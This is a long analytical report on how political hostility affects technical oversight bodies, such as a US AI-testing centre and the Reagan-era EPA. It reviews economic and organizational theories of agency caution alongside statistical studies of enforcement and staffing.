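# How sustained political hostility changes the behavior of technical oversight bodies

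## What political hostility means and which bodies face it

Governments employ specialists to find out things that elected leaders cannot judge for themselves, such as why an airliner crashed, whether a drug works or how easily an AI model can break into a computer network. The same leaders set these specialists' budgets, decide who runs their organizations and often control what they may publish. When leaders use those powers against an organization for years, it may grow cautious, rely more heavily on procedure, stop speaking publicly or lose its best people, or it may carry on much as before.

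A current case is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small office in the US Commerce Department that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It tests new AI models for abilities that could threaten national security. In June 2026 Trump administration officials told it to stop publishing its assessments. Its director resigned the following month. By November the center still had no permanent head, and two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026).

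Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* story of June 9, describes the halt as a pause in public reports on model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order. Testing would apparently continue inside government. Since the halt, the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has added assessments of three Chinese models and two guidance documents on method to its public list of releases. None of the entries added since then is about an American model. But the assessments the center released shortly before the halt also dealt with a Chinese company, DeepSeek, so the list alone cannot show what the order removed.

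### The bodies

In this report, a technical oversight body is a public organization whose job is to measure, test, investigate or regulate something that takes expert knowledge to judge. These bodies differ most in what they can force others to do.

Regulators have enforcement powers. The US car-safety regulator, which ABC News contrasts with the US AI center CAISSI, crash-tests cars with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. Investigators, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, have no such powers. The Board works out why a plane or train crashed and issues recommendations, which the airline or the regulator may decline. Research and testing bodies produce measurements and leave the decisions to someone else. CAISSI is in this third group. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*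 page, its remit consists largely of voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations and help with voluntary standards. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, also lacks regulatory powers, although Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits it with more influence across its own government. Both are AI evaluation bodies, government organizations that test AI models for dangerous capabilities or weaknesses.

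These differences affect what outsiders can observe. A regulator's inspections, fines and rules can be counted, and the counts fall if it retreats. A testing body has only its findings and whatever access companies choose to grant, so an instruction not to publish removes nearly everything an outsider could have seen, even if the work continues. Industry's position can differ too. Regulated firms often want a weaker regulator, but OpenAI called for the AI center to be strengthened the week before the halt became public.

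### The instruments

Political hostility means repeated action by elected leaders or their appointees that is meant to weaken an oversight body. A single budget cut in a year when every department loses money does not qualify, nor does a clumsy reorganization by people who wanted the body to succeed. Motive is hard to prove, so observers have to infer it from the pattern of actions, and some cases will remain disputed.

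| Instrument | How it reaches daily work |
|---|---|
| Budget | Vacancies stay open, and the body runs fewer tests and inspections on older equipment |
| Appointments and dismissals | A new head sets priorities and signs off reports, and staff notice what cost the last head the job |
| Public attack | Managers spend their days answering accusations, and outside experts think twice before joining or cooperating |
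| Limits on remit | Topics or cases move elsewhere, and the data and contacts that came with them go too |
| Control of publication | Findings wait for clearance, and staff learn which subjects get stuck |

Appointments can amount to politicization, which means filling an agency's posts with people chosen for loyalty instead of expertise. A dismissal alone is not proof of politicization, since the replacement may be well qualified.

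The AI center has faced four of the five forms of hostility. When the administration renamed it in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Dept to Reorganize AI Safety Institute to Advance AI Development*. In April 2026 the center lost a director, the AI researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. The executive order of June 2 then told the Treasury and two security agencies to build a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of advanced models, which some officials thought duplicated the center's work. Controls on what the center publishes came the same month. It is less clear whether the center has faced the fifth form, a budget cut. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, but that doesn't show that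 its funding was cut.

All this is less clearly hostile than the list suggests. After Lutnick's remarks, many observers expected the center to stop testing for safety and promote the industry instead. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) found that the center had kept testing and publishing. Some people also think its new tie to the White House could bring it more prominence and money.

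### Four outcomes to look for

Risk aversion means avoiding decisions that could draw criticism even when the evidence supports them. A regulator might decline to order a recall despite good crash data, or a testing body might label a clear result "inconclusive". Caution when the evidence is thin is not risk aversion in this sense, because it is good practice.

Proceduralism means putting defensible process ahead of results. Typical signs are extra reviews, sign-offs and paperwork whose main use is to protect the body if someone attacks it later. It is easy to confuse with rigor because an additional reviewer can improve a report by catching errors, but one who only adds a signature delays it.

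Silence covers findings that exist but do not come out, along with warnings and public explanations that officials would once have given.

Oversight bodies lose experts both when staff leave and when others never apply, and small bodies are affected quickly. In *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN report from August 2026, Gold put the AI center's staff at roughly 30. An AI policy expert told CNN that "you have to be a missionary to do this job".

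A body can show one of these outcomes without the others. For example, it might keep all its scientists but publish nothing, or publish on schedule even though its staff can no longer tell good measurements from bad ones.

### Orders and guesses

An oversight body may change its behavior because a superior demanded it or because staff guessed what a superior would want. When a report fails to appear, the public cannot see which of these happened. Ordered silence means not publishing because a superior has forbidden it. Strategic silence means choosing not to speak or publish in order to protect the body. Anticipatory compliance is a broader term for any change a body makes to suit a hostile superior before being ordered to, including changes in what it tests, whom it hires and how it words a conclusion.

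The handling of the center's May 5, 2026 announcement is a fairly clear example of an order. The announcement said that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the center early access to their models. According to Gold's sources, the White House had the notice deleted a few days later because it would conflict with the coming executive order. The center also received instructions to stop communicating with the public and to stay away from interagency meetings.

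A complaint from Congress is much harder to classify. In Khanna (2026), a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic representative Ro Khanna objects that the center has stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the administration's AI Action Plan had called for. The summary of a later assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 (CAISI, 2026) is consistent with the complaint. Its key findings cover general capability, cyber skills and resistance to misuse, but not propaganda. Nobody has given a public reason. An official may have forbidden the topic, or staff may have decided that it would bring trouble. It is also possible that a staff of 30 had time only for the tests they thought most urgent, in which case neither label applies.

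The distinction matters for any remedy. A legislature can question the person who gave an order, a successor can overrule it, and the reports should resume once it lapses. Anticipatory compliance has no single person behind it and may last as long as staff expect trouble. It can also spread to subjects that nobody forbade, so when documents are missing, a rough way to detect it is to check whether the body has also gone quiet on subjects outside the order. The AI center kept issuing guidance on method after June, which is weak evidence that it had not gone quiet of its own accord. Many cases are probably mixtures, in which a superior gives a loose instruction and staff decide how far it reaches.

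### When a change counts as damage

Elected leaders are entitled to redirect agencies, and voters chose them partly to do so. Some agencies deserve the criticism they get, since they can be slow, too close to the firms they oversee, or plainly wrong.

Bertelli and Busuioc (2020) take this objection further in *Reputation‐Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power*. They define an agency's reputation as what the audiences that matter believe about its results, expertise, procedural fairness and ethics. They argue that a strong reputation weakens both the rules politicians write beforehand to control an agency and their monitoring of it afterwards. Taking on an admired agency is politically risky, so politicians do it less, and they hesitate to restrict the agency when they give it new tasks. The agency draws its support from professional groups, industry and the media,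 none of which voters elected. It can also build up skills for the policies it prefers, until politicians have to choose between the agency's policy done well and their own done badly. And its audiences may be mistaken about how expert it is.

Bertelli and Busuioc accept that agencies with this kind of authority often make better policy, but they object that other scholars count this benefit and ignore that citizens have less say. They don't measure how often agencies escape control in this way, and they call for empirical work on the question. Still, their argument means that a change in an agency's behavior after years of pressure is not by itself evidence of harm, because the pressure may simply have been legitimate democratic control.

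A drop in output is therefore not damage in itself. A government may tell its testers to stop studying one risk and take up another. It may also change their vocabulary. The center's latest draft guidance, for example, uses "SI", for super intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. There can also be good reasons for secrecy. In a letter to two White House officials, the Republican senator Ted Budd accepts that hostile states could exploit weaknesses in American models and welcomes the National Security Agency's part in the testing (Budd, 2026). He still asks that the center's research be published "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers.

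But the objection has a limit. In the arrangement that Bertelli and Busuioc treat as ideal, officials have real expertise and use it to serve the aims of elected leaders. Leaders gain nothing from testers who can no longer tell whether a model can write working attack code, or who can tell but don't report it. So the test for damage, from here on, is whether the body can still reach and report correct findings. Reaching them takes technical competence, meaning the staff, methods, data and access that the work requires. Reporting them means telling the people who must act and, unless there is a good reason for secrecy, outsiders who can check the method.

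The AI center seems to pass in its work on Chinese models. About six weeks after news of the halt, it published a competent joint study with its British counterpart, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers gave the model ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The study openly reports its weak points, including that the network had no active defenders and that the overall cyber score rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

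An outsider can say much less about American models. Transformer notes that the safety documents for several leading OpenAI and Anthropic models list weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American center. The center may have searched less thoroughly, or it may have shared its findings privately. Findings that Chinese models trail American ones are also welcome in Washington. A body that is allowed to publish only welcome findings fails the test, because the public can get a false picture even if each finding is correct.

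### Why measurement is hard

Because silence leaves few records, much of what is known about the AI center in 2026 comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. It is unclear even why the center's second director that year left. Khanna's letter says at one point that he resigned, and at another it cites reports that the White House ousted him. A researcher coding departures as voluntary or forced would have to choose between the two accounts.

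Other changes also happen during hostile periods. Between April and August 2026, the center gained and lost a director, an executive order reorganized the testing of AI models, and Anthropic withheld a model, Mythos, from general release because it considered the model too dangerous. A before-and-after comparison of the center's output would mix the effects of all these events. A body's work can also cause the hostility, since politicians may target a body because its work had already declined or because it had just found something important.

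Some oversight bodies do not survive political hostility. The US Congress cut off funding for its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, leaving researchers no new reports to count and no current staff to survey. Studies of agencies under attack mostly describe the survivors. They miss the worst damage if hostile leaders tend to abolish the weakest bodies, and they make agencies look more compliant than they are if leaders tend to abolish those that resist.

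## Theories of why a criticized agency becomes cautious

*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, by the economist Clare Leaver (2007), showed how officials who are honest and want to do good work can still make decisions they expect to be wrong because they fear criticism. The economist Hilton coined the phrase "minimal squawk" in 1972 for regulators who kept companies quiet in the hope of landing a job with them. Laws have since prevented most such moves, and Leaver's version involves no job offers or bribes.

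### The minimal squawk model

A regulator oversees an electricity company's prices. The company's unavoidable costs are equally likely to be low or high, and only the company knows which. The regulator can be tough and open a review to cut the company's revenue, or be lenient and do nothing. It should be tough if costs are low and lenient if they are high, since a company that cannot recover its costs is likely to skimp on investment the public needs.

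The regulator sees only a signal of the costs, such as her staff's reading of the accounts. Able regulators get more accurate signals, and each regulator knows whether she is able. An outside evaluator, who stands for future employers or professional peers, does not know, so he judges from what happens how likely she is to be able. She gains W from a right decision, plus d times the probability the evaluator assigns to her being able, where d measures how much she cares about her reputation.

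The company moves first. Whatever its costs, it prefers leniency, so it announces that it will publicize tough decisions that turn out to be wrong and never comment on lenient ones.

Suppose an able regulator's signal is right 90% of the time and a less able one's 60%. In a group of 100 regulators of each kind, all following their signals, 50 make tough decisions. The able group gets 45 of these right and 5 wrong, while the less able group gets 30 right and 20 wrong. If the company doesn't attack a tough decision, the evaluator can tell that it was right and puts the chance that the regulator is able at 45 in 75, or 0.6. If the company exposes a tough decision as wrong, the chance is 5 in 25, or 0.2. After a lenient decision the chance stays at 0.5, because the company is silent whether the decision was right or wrong.

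Suppose a less able regulator receives a signal that calls for toughness. If she follows it, she will be right with probability 0.6, and the evaluator's expected belief will be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44. If she is lenient, she will be right with probability only 0.4, but the evaluator's belief is certain to stay at 0.5.

| Regulator whose signal calls for toughness | Payoff from toughness | Payoff from leniency |
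|---|---|---|
| Less able | 0.6W + 0.44d | 0.4W + 0.5d |
| Able | 0.9W + 0.56d | 0.1W + 0.5d |

The less able regulator loses 0.2W and gains 0.06d by being lenient, so she prefers leniency once d exceeds about 3.3W. The able regulator never faces this conflict, because her tough decisions usually hold up and the company's threat gives her a chance to prove it. Both kinds of regulator are lenient when the signal favors leniency.

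Less able regulators will not always choose leniency, though. If the evaluator expected them to, he would treat any tough decision as proof of ability and put the chance that a lenient regulator is able at only 1 in 3 (50 able regulators among 150 lenient ones). A less able regulator could then pass for an able one just by being tough. In equilibrium, the state in which nobody gains by changing behavior, less able regulators therefore follow a tough signal only some of the time, just often enough to make following it and ignoring it equally attractive.

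The resulting bias is smaller than the verbal account implies. With the numbers above and d at ten times W, the less able regulator still follows a tough signal about 91% of the time, and the figure never drops below about 87%, however large d becomes. Even in the extreme case, where able regulators are almost never wrong and less able ones are almost guessing, it stays above one half. The bias is limited because the evaluator is skeptical of leniency. If his belief stayed at 0.5 after every lenient decision, all the less able regulators would ignore tough signals once d passed the threshold. Minimal squawk should therefore do more harm where the audience doesn't ask why an agency was lenient.

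### From an angry company to a hostile government

Leaver wrote about companies' complaints, so reading political hostility as a rise in d is an inference, though her account of d gives it some support. A regulator gets satisfaction from good decisions while she is in office but benefits from her reputation after she leaves, so d is higher when her term is shorter. Leaver's formula is d = 1/((1 + i)^(T+1) − 1), where T is the length of the term in years and i is the annual discount rate. At a rate of 5%, d is about 2.9 for a five-year term, 3.6 for a four-year term and 9.8 for a one-year term. If W is 1, the less able regulator follows her signals in a five-year job and starts to hide in a four-year one. Leaver used this link between term length and d to test the model on US state utility commissions. An official who could lose her post any week, like the director who lasted four days at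 the US AI center, is in much the same position as one with a very short term.

But political hostility may not always make officials cautious. An official who expects to be dismissed whatever she decides has nothing to gain from caution. Her evaluators may also admire defiance, especially if they are fellow scientists.

Leaver's model assumes an evaluator who wants to know whether the regulator is good at her job, but a hostile politician may want only a particular answer. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* raises a similar objection about regulated firms, which can be the evaluators who matter most because they sometimes hire the officials who regulated them. If the person with power over an official's career rewards convenient findings instead of correct ones, the most able staff have as much reason to give in to pressure as the least able.

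The critic's honesty also matters. In Leaver's model, the company can stay silent or reveal the truth, but it cannot lie. A politician, however, can denounce every unwelcome finding, right or wrong. Evaluators who understand this would learn nothing from the denunciations, and when evaluators learn nothing about whether decisions were right, both kinds of regulator in the model follow their signals. A critic who attacks only real mistakes should therefore distort an agency's work more than one who attacks everything, at least when the audience can tell the two apart. An audience that can't will treat false accusations as true, and the agency will again be under pressure.

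### When critics attack leniency

These results depend on which mistakes critics publicize. Suppose instead that critics expose wrongly lenient decisions and ignore tough ones. The evaluator's belief then rises to 0.6 after a lenient decision that survives, falls to 0.2 after one that is exposed, and stays at 0.5 after a tough one. A less able regulator whose signal calls for leniency gets 0.6W + 0.44d from following it and 0.4W + 0.5d from being tough, so above the same threshold she is sometimes too tough.

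Under the model, criticism can therefore make an oversight body either stricter or more lenient, depending on which kind of error hostile politicians complain about. A car-safety agency that Congress attacks for missing a deadly defect may order recalls on thin evidence, while the same agency, attacked for burdening manufacturers, may let real defects pass. For a testing body, the safe choice might even be a finding of "inconclusive," which gives critics on either side little to expose.

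The bias disappears from the model if critics expose mistakes of both kinds, because a less able regulator can no longer avoid exposure by erring in one direction. It also disappears if nobody exposes any mistakes. Leaver expects the problem to shrink as the number of informed interest groups grows, but she notes that consumer and environmental groups may struggle to organize, which leaves companies as the only vocal group. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits Of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, found a related weakness in agencies whose superiors monitor them through customer complaints. Officials may avoid complaints by giving customers what they ask for, even when it is the wrong decision.

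### Reputation and the retreat to procedure

In Leaver's model, a regulator tries to prove one quality to one evaluator. Real agencies answer to legislators, courts, companies, scientists and the press, who want different things from them. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter built a theory of agency reputation around these differing demands, drawing largely on the history of the US Food and Drug Administration.

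Carpenter divides an agency's reputation into four dimensions: results, expertise, procedural fairness and ethics. *A Multidimensional Reputation Barometer for Public Agencies* (Overman, Busuioc and Wood, 2020) describes the procedural dimension, which includes whether an agency follows standard rules about which evidence to admit and deals properly with conflicts of interest. An agency can be strong on one dimension and weak on another, and two audiences can disagree about the same agency.

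Carpenter's account of the US Post Office in the early twentieth century, which Bertelli and Busuioc retell, shows how reputation can protect an agency. The Post Office had supporters in both parties, so national politicians could not break up the coalition behind it. A hostile leader therefore has good reason to attack an agency's reputation before its budget or remit.

An agency can become more procedural because of how it answers criticism. Suppose a minister accuses a testing body of bias. Its results are a weak defense because nobody can see the accidents that its warnings prevented. Most listeners can't judge its technical work, and an appeal to ethics against an elected minister invites the charge that staff are playing politics. Procedure is easier to defend because staff control it almost completely and can document it within a week, and auditors and judges know how to assess it.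 So the body adds a second reviewer, then a legal check, then a form recording that both took place. Each addition is defensible, and removing any of them later would look reckless. Over time, documentation takes up hours that staff once spent on testing.

Rimkutė (2019), in *Building organizational reputation in the European regulatory state*, predicted that European Union agencies under greater threat would put more stress on procedure and ethics in their publications, reasoning that people accept decisions more readily when they think the process was fair. The agencies instead put more stress on technical quality. This finding concerns the words in official documents, which may not match how staff spend their time.

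Her explanation of the result also comes from reputation theory, in which agencies respond most strongly to threats to what makes them distinctive. For EU agencies that is expertise, so a body known for its science would answer an attack with more science. But the theory can now explain opposite reactions, so it is testable only if the researcher says beforehand which audience the agency most needs and which dimension of its reputation the attack has damaged. Carpenter's advice, as Rimkutė quotes it, is to "look at the audience, and look at the threats".

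A survey by Overman and colleagues raises doubt about whether procedure works as a defense at all. They questioned people and companies that deal with the EU's chemicals regulator, and found that respondents needed direct contact with the agency to judge its reputation separately on each of four dimensions. An earlier survey by other researchers had found that ordinary citizens formed only one general impression. If that holds elsewhere, an extra layer of review may reassure companies and lawyers who know the agency, but voters who hear a minister attack it on television may never notice the review.

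### Avoiding blame

The British scholar Christopher Hood starts from a simpler idea. People notice harm more than an equal amount of good and remember it longer, so officials usually benefit more from avoiding blame than from earning credit. In *The Blame Game* (2011) he describes how governments act on this. Officials can try to control how the public sees a problem, for instance by staying quiet until attention moves on. They can shift responsibility by handing a task to a contractor or sharing it with another body. They can also change how they work so that it is hard to blame anyone for a bad outcome, by following a written protocol to the letter, copying similar bodies or dropping the service that draws complaints.

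Capable staff have this incentive too. Even an excellent crash investigator knows that critics can blame her for a conclusion that was reasonable at the time. Blame avoidance theory also differs from Leaver's model on what happens when critics attack mistakes of every kind. In Leaver's model, criticism from all sides restores good decisions. In Hood's account, officials can instead arrange for someone else to make the decision.

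The easiest way for a body that measures things to avoid blame is to publish a number without interpreting it. Suppose a device passes nine safety trials out of ten. Somebody has to judge whether that is good enough, and that person may have to defend the judgment before a legislative committee. If the report gives only the score, no one at the agency has made that judgment. A fixed pass mark offers similar protection, because staff can say they only applied the rule.

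Yet setting a pass mark in advance is also good scientific practice, since it stops testers from bending the standard to suit the result. Blame avoidance shows in how staff respond when the protocol plainly gives a wrong answer, for example when a device passes every listed test and then fails in a way that nobody listed. A defensive body reports the pass in such cases, instead of reporting the failure and saying that the test was inadequate, as a rigorous body would.

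The motives for joint reports also need careful interpretation. Two bodies may publish together to split the blame, or because two teams with different equipment learn more than one team would.

### Rigidity under threat

The explanations so far treat caution as a choice officials make because it benefits them. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that threat also changes how people and organizations think. They described the same two effects in individuals, groups and organizations. People take in less information, because they narrow their attention and use fewer channels. Control also tightens, as fewer, more senior people make the decisions. Both effects push an organization toward the responses it already knows best.

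In a testing agency, this might begin when the director asks to approve every external email. Staff stop calling outside researchers because each call now needs permission. The director, who hears less from outside and has more to approve, keeps last year's test plan because it requires no new decision. Nobody has calculated that keeping it is safer for their careers.

Staw and colleagues predicted that a threat can either unite a group or divide it. Members who blame outsiders and think they can win rally behind the leader and play down dissent. If they blame the group's own failings, or expect to lose, cohesion drops, the leader's position weakens and dissent comes into the open. A political attack that an agency's staff regard as plainly unfair should therefore unite them around their director and create pressure not to raise awkward doubts about the agency's own work. An attack that half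 the staff think is justified, or that looks certain to end in closure, should produce arguments, leaks and resignations.

They did not consider rigidity always a mistake. When circumstances change slowly, falling back on a method that has worked before may be the best response. Rigidity becomes dangerous when circumstances change so much that past experience no longer applies. A bridge inspectorate can probably rely on its old methods for a few years, but a body that tests AI models cannot if its old tests are too easy to reveal anything about new models.

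The evidence for the thesis is weaker than its fame suggests. Staw and colleagues based it entirely on earlier research, and the studies of individuals came largely from the 1940s and 1950s. They acknowledged that those studies did not all define "threat" and "control" the same way, which made their own conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. More than forty years later, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, found that many researchers who cite the theory depart from its assumptions, and that it is still unclear which kinds of threat produce rigid responses. In newer research on companies, *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism*, Asija and Ringov used a quasi-natural experiment, in which outside events expose some firms to a threat and spare others. They found that the threat of losing knowledge can make a firm's research less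 adaptable. A government laboratory that fears losing its scientists may react the same way, but a hostile government can also take away an agency's funding and legal right to exist, whereas a firm that loses knowledge to a rival still has its customers and its legal right to exist.

### Expertise that nobody can use

Staff at an agency under attack may also stop building expertise. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, asked why anyone would spend years mastering the details of a government job when much of that knowledge is of little use elsewhere. An inspector who learns an agency's records system, its legal procedures and the quirks of the plants she visits benefits only if she keeps the job and can use what she knows. Economists call this a hold-up problem because, once she has put in the effort, somebody else decides whether she benefits from it.

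Their model is a game between a legislature and an official over two periods. In each period the legislature decides how much discretion to grant, meaning how wide a range of policies the official may choose from. The outcome is y = x + ω, where x is the policy chosen and ω is everything the official does not control, such as how poisonous a new chemical turns out to be. An official who puts in the effort to become an expert learns ω before choosing x and can adjust for it, while one who doesn't has to guess. The official then decides whether she wants to stay for the second period, and if she does, she keeps her post only with some probability. The legislature, which has seen whether she became an expert, then sets her discretion again.

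In Gailmard and Patty's model, some officials, called zealots, care about policy outcomes, while others, called slackers, care only about material rewards. Slackers never invest in expertise, because they place no value on discretion over policy. Zealots invest only when they have both reasonable job security and real influence over policy. Without both, the agency fills up with people who learn little and soon leave.

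A calculation simpler than the model itself shows how the damage can begin before anyone loses a job. Suppose that learning a specialty takes an official 3 units of effort and gives her 2 units of satisfaction for each year she uses it, up to two years. With a secure job, she gains 4 units for 3 units of effort, so she learns it. If she thinks the chance of keeping her job into the second year is below one half, her expected gain falls below 3, and she doesn't. If her superiors ignore or bury everything she finds, she gains nothing and won't learn the specialty even with a secure job.

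Political hostility can weaken staff's motive to learn by threatening their job security through dismissals and their discretion through limits on what the body may study or publish. This theory fits testing bodies less well because their staff make no policy. For them, the nearest equivalent to discretion is knowing that somebody acts on their findings. That would mean secrecy alone need not destroy testers' motive to learn, as long as their classified reports are used in decisions rather than ignored.

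In the model, the officials who become experts are the ones with policy views of their own, and no equilibrium includes a neutral expert. Gailmard and Patty call the result "politicized competence", which is different from hiring for loyalty. This is awkward for defenders of independent agencies, because a politician who complains that an agency's experts have an agenda may be right. But a leader who removes everyone with strong views about car safety will probably also remove most of the people who were willing to spend ten years learning how cars fail.

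The argument covers only skills that lose some of their value outside government. People learn portable skills because other employers pay for them. An engineer who can test AI models will therefore keep her general skills sharp whatever the government does, and hostility will probably lead her to take them elsewhere. But she may never learn the skills specific to the public job, such as comparing rival companies' models fairly or using secret intelligence about attackers to design a test. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) likewise concluded from their own model that the pay and promotion rules suited to keeping motivated experts differ greatly depending on whether an agency's skills are in demand in the private sector. They also note that any remedy is limited because politicians cannot bind themselves by contract to stop meddling.

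### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these mechanisms can operate in one agency at once, and none requires an order from above, but they should have different effects. Minimal squawk should affect only the kinds of decisions whose mistakes critics publicize, and it should fade as the criticism does. Rigidity should also affect work that nobody has attacked, because a director who centralizes control rarely does so for only one subject. The effects of lost expertise appear slowly and outlast the hostility, because a new government can restore a budget in a year but needs much longer to rebuild a decade of experience.

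| Mechanism | Predicted behavior | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal squawk | Less able officials avoid decisions whose mistakes critics would publicize | Decisions drift in one direction, and drift the other way if critics start exposing the opposite mistake |
| Reputation | The agency defends whichever quality its most important audience doubts, often by adding procedure | More reviews, sign-offs and published rules, or more stress on scientific method |
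| Blame avoidance | Staff arrange the work so that nobody owns a bad outcome | Scores without verdicts, tasks passed to other bodies, services quietly dropped |
| Threat-rigidity | Leaders centralize control and staff fall back on familiar methods | Senior approval for routine matters, outdated tests, fewer outside contacts |
| Expertise investment | Officials stop learning skills that only this job rewards, or leave | Short careers, little new work on methods, growing reliance on contractors |

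## Statistical studies of enforcement, rulemaking and staffing

If political hostility makes regulators cautious, the number of inspections, fines, investigations or rules should start to fall when the hostility begins. Few statistical studies measure hostility directly. Most measure something that often comes with it, such as insecure jobs, budget cuts, public embarrassment or overseers who disagree with the agency, so each covers only part of the question. Nearly all the studies are of American agencies that regulate companies.

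### Short terms and electricity prices

Leaver tested her minimal squawk model, in which officials avoid decisions whose mistakes critics would publicize, on 99 electric utilities in 39 US states between 1982 and 1990. A state commission set the revenue each utility could earn. Utilities whose costs had risen had good reason to request a review of that figure, while those whose costs had fallen preferred not to. Customers would therefore benefit from lower costs only if the commission opened a review itself, which was the tough decision in her model. Under her model, commissioners with short terms should open fewer such reviews because they have more reason to worry about their next job.

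Under a rival theory, commissions with long terms should be more lenient because companies have more time to win regulators over with bribes or favors.

Five states changed the length of their commissioners' terms during the period, and the average in those states fell from 6.6 to 4.8 years. Pennsylvania made the largest change, from ten years to five. Leaver compared the five with 24 states that kept terms of six years or more.

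| Commissions | Utilities facing a new review in 1982 | Utilities facing a new review in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their terms | 63.6% | 4.6% |
| Kept long terms | 57.1% | 24.5% |

Reviews became rarer in both groups, but the drop was 26 percentage points larger where terms had changed. With five such states, the difference is significant only at the 10% level. Leaver also looked at 11 states that shortened terms between 1976 and 1988. In those states, the share of utilities under review dropped by about 20 percentage points after the change, with no clear trend before or after it.

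Her main estimates use all 891 yearly observations and control for each utility's costs, the previous year's reviews and other features of the commission. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the probability of a review by about 6 percentage points on average. The effect was about 12 points for utilities whose costs had fallen most and zero for those whose costs had risen most. This pattern fits minimal squawk and contradicts the theory about bribes.

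The records do not consistently show whether the utility or the commission asked for a review, so longer terms might simply have encouraged utilities to ask for higher prices. If so, household prices should have risen with term length, but Leaver found that each extra year of term was associated with a price about 0.067 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. She estimates that this saves the average household about $20 a year, which is probably too high. Her estimate assumes that a household used 105 million BTU of electricity, or about 30,800 kilowatt-hours. That is roughly three times what a typical American home uses and looks like a figure for all fuels combined. At 10,000 kilowatt-hours the saving is under $7.

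Experience is another possible explanation, since commissioners who serve longer have more time to learn how to run a review. Leaver replies that commissioners keep their experience when a legislature shortens their terms, so a loss of learning should have caused a gradual decline instead of a sudden drop. Her reply is reasonable, but settling the question would require following individual commissioners through their terms, which she left for later research.

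It is also unclear how much Leaver's results reflect hostility, because the data show that some states shortened terms but not why. She partly measured the effects of hostility if some legislators wanted to weaken a commission they disliked, but only the effects of insecure jobs if they were just tidying up the law. A commissioner with four years left is also much more secure than an official whom a president can dismiss at any time.

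### The Environmental Protection Agency under Reagan

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced open hostility in the early 1980s. President Ronald Reagan, who took office in January 1981, filled its senior posts with opponents of regulation. The new head, Anne Gorsuch, oversaw a 22 percent budget cut in less than two years, according to The Daily Climate's *Profiles in Scourges*. She resigned in March 1983 while Congress was investigating the agency.

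Wood (1988), in *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements*, examined the Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement of air pollution rules from 1977 to 1985. He modeled how monthly enforcement normally varied, including how each month's figure depended on earlier ones, and then estimated whether it shifted at particular dates. If presidents control agencies, enforcement should have fallen soon after Reagan's appointees arrived.

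Wikisum's *Wood*, a set of graduate students' reading notes whose publisher does not vouch for their accuracy, gives the fullest account of the sequence here. According to the notes, enforcement jumped when Reagan took office, apparently because staff wanted to do as much as they could before the expected cuts. It stayed high for several months under the new leadership and fell only when the 1982 budget took effect, almost a year after the inauguration. When Gorsuch left, enforcement immediately returned to its 1980 level and kept rising.

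Wood concluded that elected leaders have limited influence over an agency with substantial resources and the zeal to use them, and that such an agency can even move in the opposite direction from what they want. His findings are evidence against the idea that hostility always produces caution, but they also show that resistance can fail, because enforcement fell once the agency lost funding.

Staff zeal may explain less of the rebound than Wood thought. A legal review of 1984 in the Environmental Law Reporter (1985) also described "renewed vitality" in clean-air enforcement. But by then the agency had a new head, William Ruckelshaus. EPA Journal's *Discharging Enforcement Responsibilities* (1984) reports that he told enforcement officials in January 1984 that the agency needed a firm program, so staff who enforced the law vigorously that year were doing what their boss had asked. The months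 of high activity under Gorsuch are better evidence of independence, because staff were then acting against her wishes.

When Wood combined his monthly figures into yearly totals, the agency appeared to obey Reagan, because the months of resistance and the months of retreat were added together. Any study that compares whole years has the same problem, including the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Making America Polluted Again* (2026), which measures the EPA's enforcement in 2025 against its record since 2005.

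Congress had approved the 1982 budget, so staff could no longer hope that either overseer would protect them from the other. Kim (2005), in *Political Institutions and Bureaucratic Autonomy in the U.S. Regulatory Policy Process*, found a similar pattern at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces workplace safety law. The overall level of enforcement shifted with the preferences of elected institutions, and officials' discretion depended on how much those institutions disagreed. Hostility from a president alone may therefore change an agency's behavior much less than hostility from a president and a legislature together.

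### Budget cuts as messages

Clean-air enforcement may have fallen in 1982 because the EPA lacked the money to do more, or because its managers took a budget cut as a warning. Daniel Carpenter, who also developed the theory of agency reputation, tried to separate these two explanations in *Adaptive Signal Processing, Hierarchy, and Budgetary Control in Federal Regulation* (1996).

If only the amount of money matters, two agencies with equal budgets should do about the same amount of work. If the message sent by a budget change matters, an agency whose budget has just been cut to a given level should do less than one whose budget has just been raised to it. Carpenter found that presidents and congressional committees control agencies through the message sent by budget changes, not through the total amount of money available.

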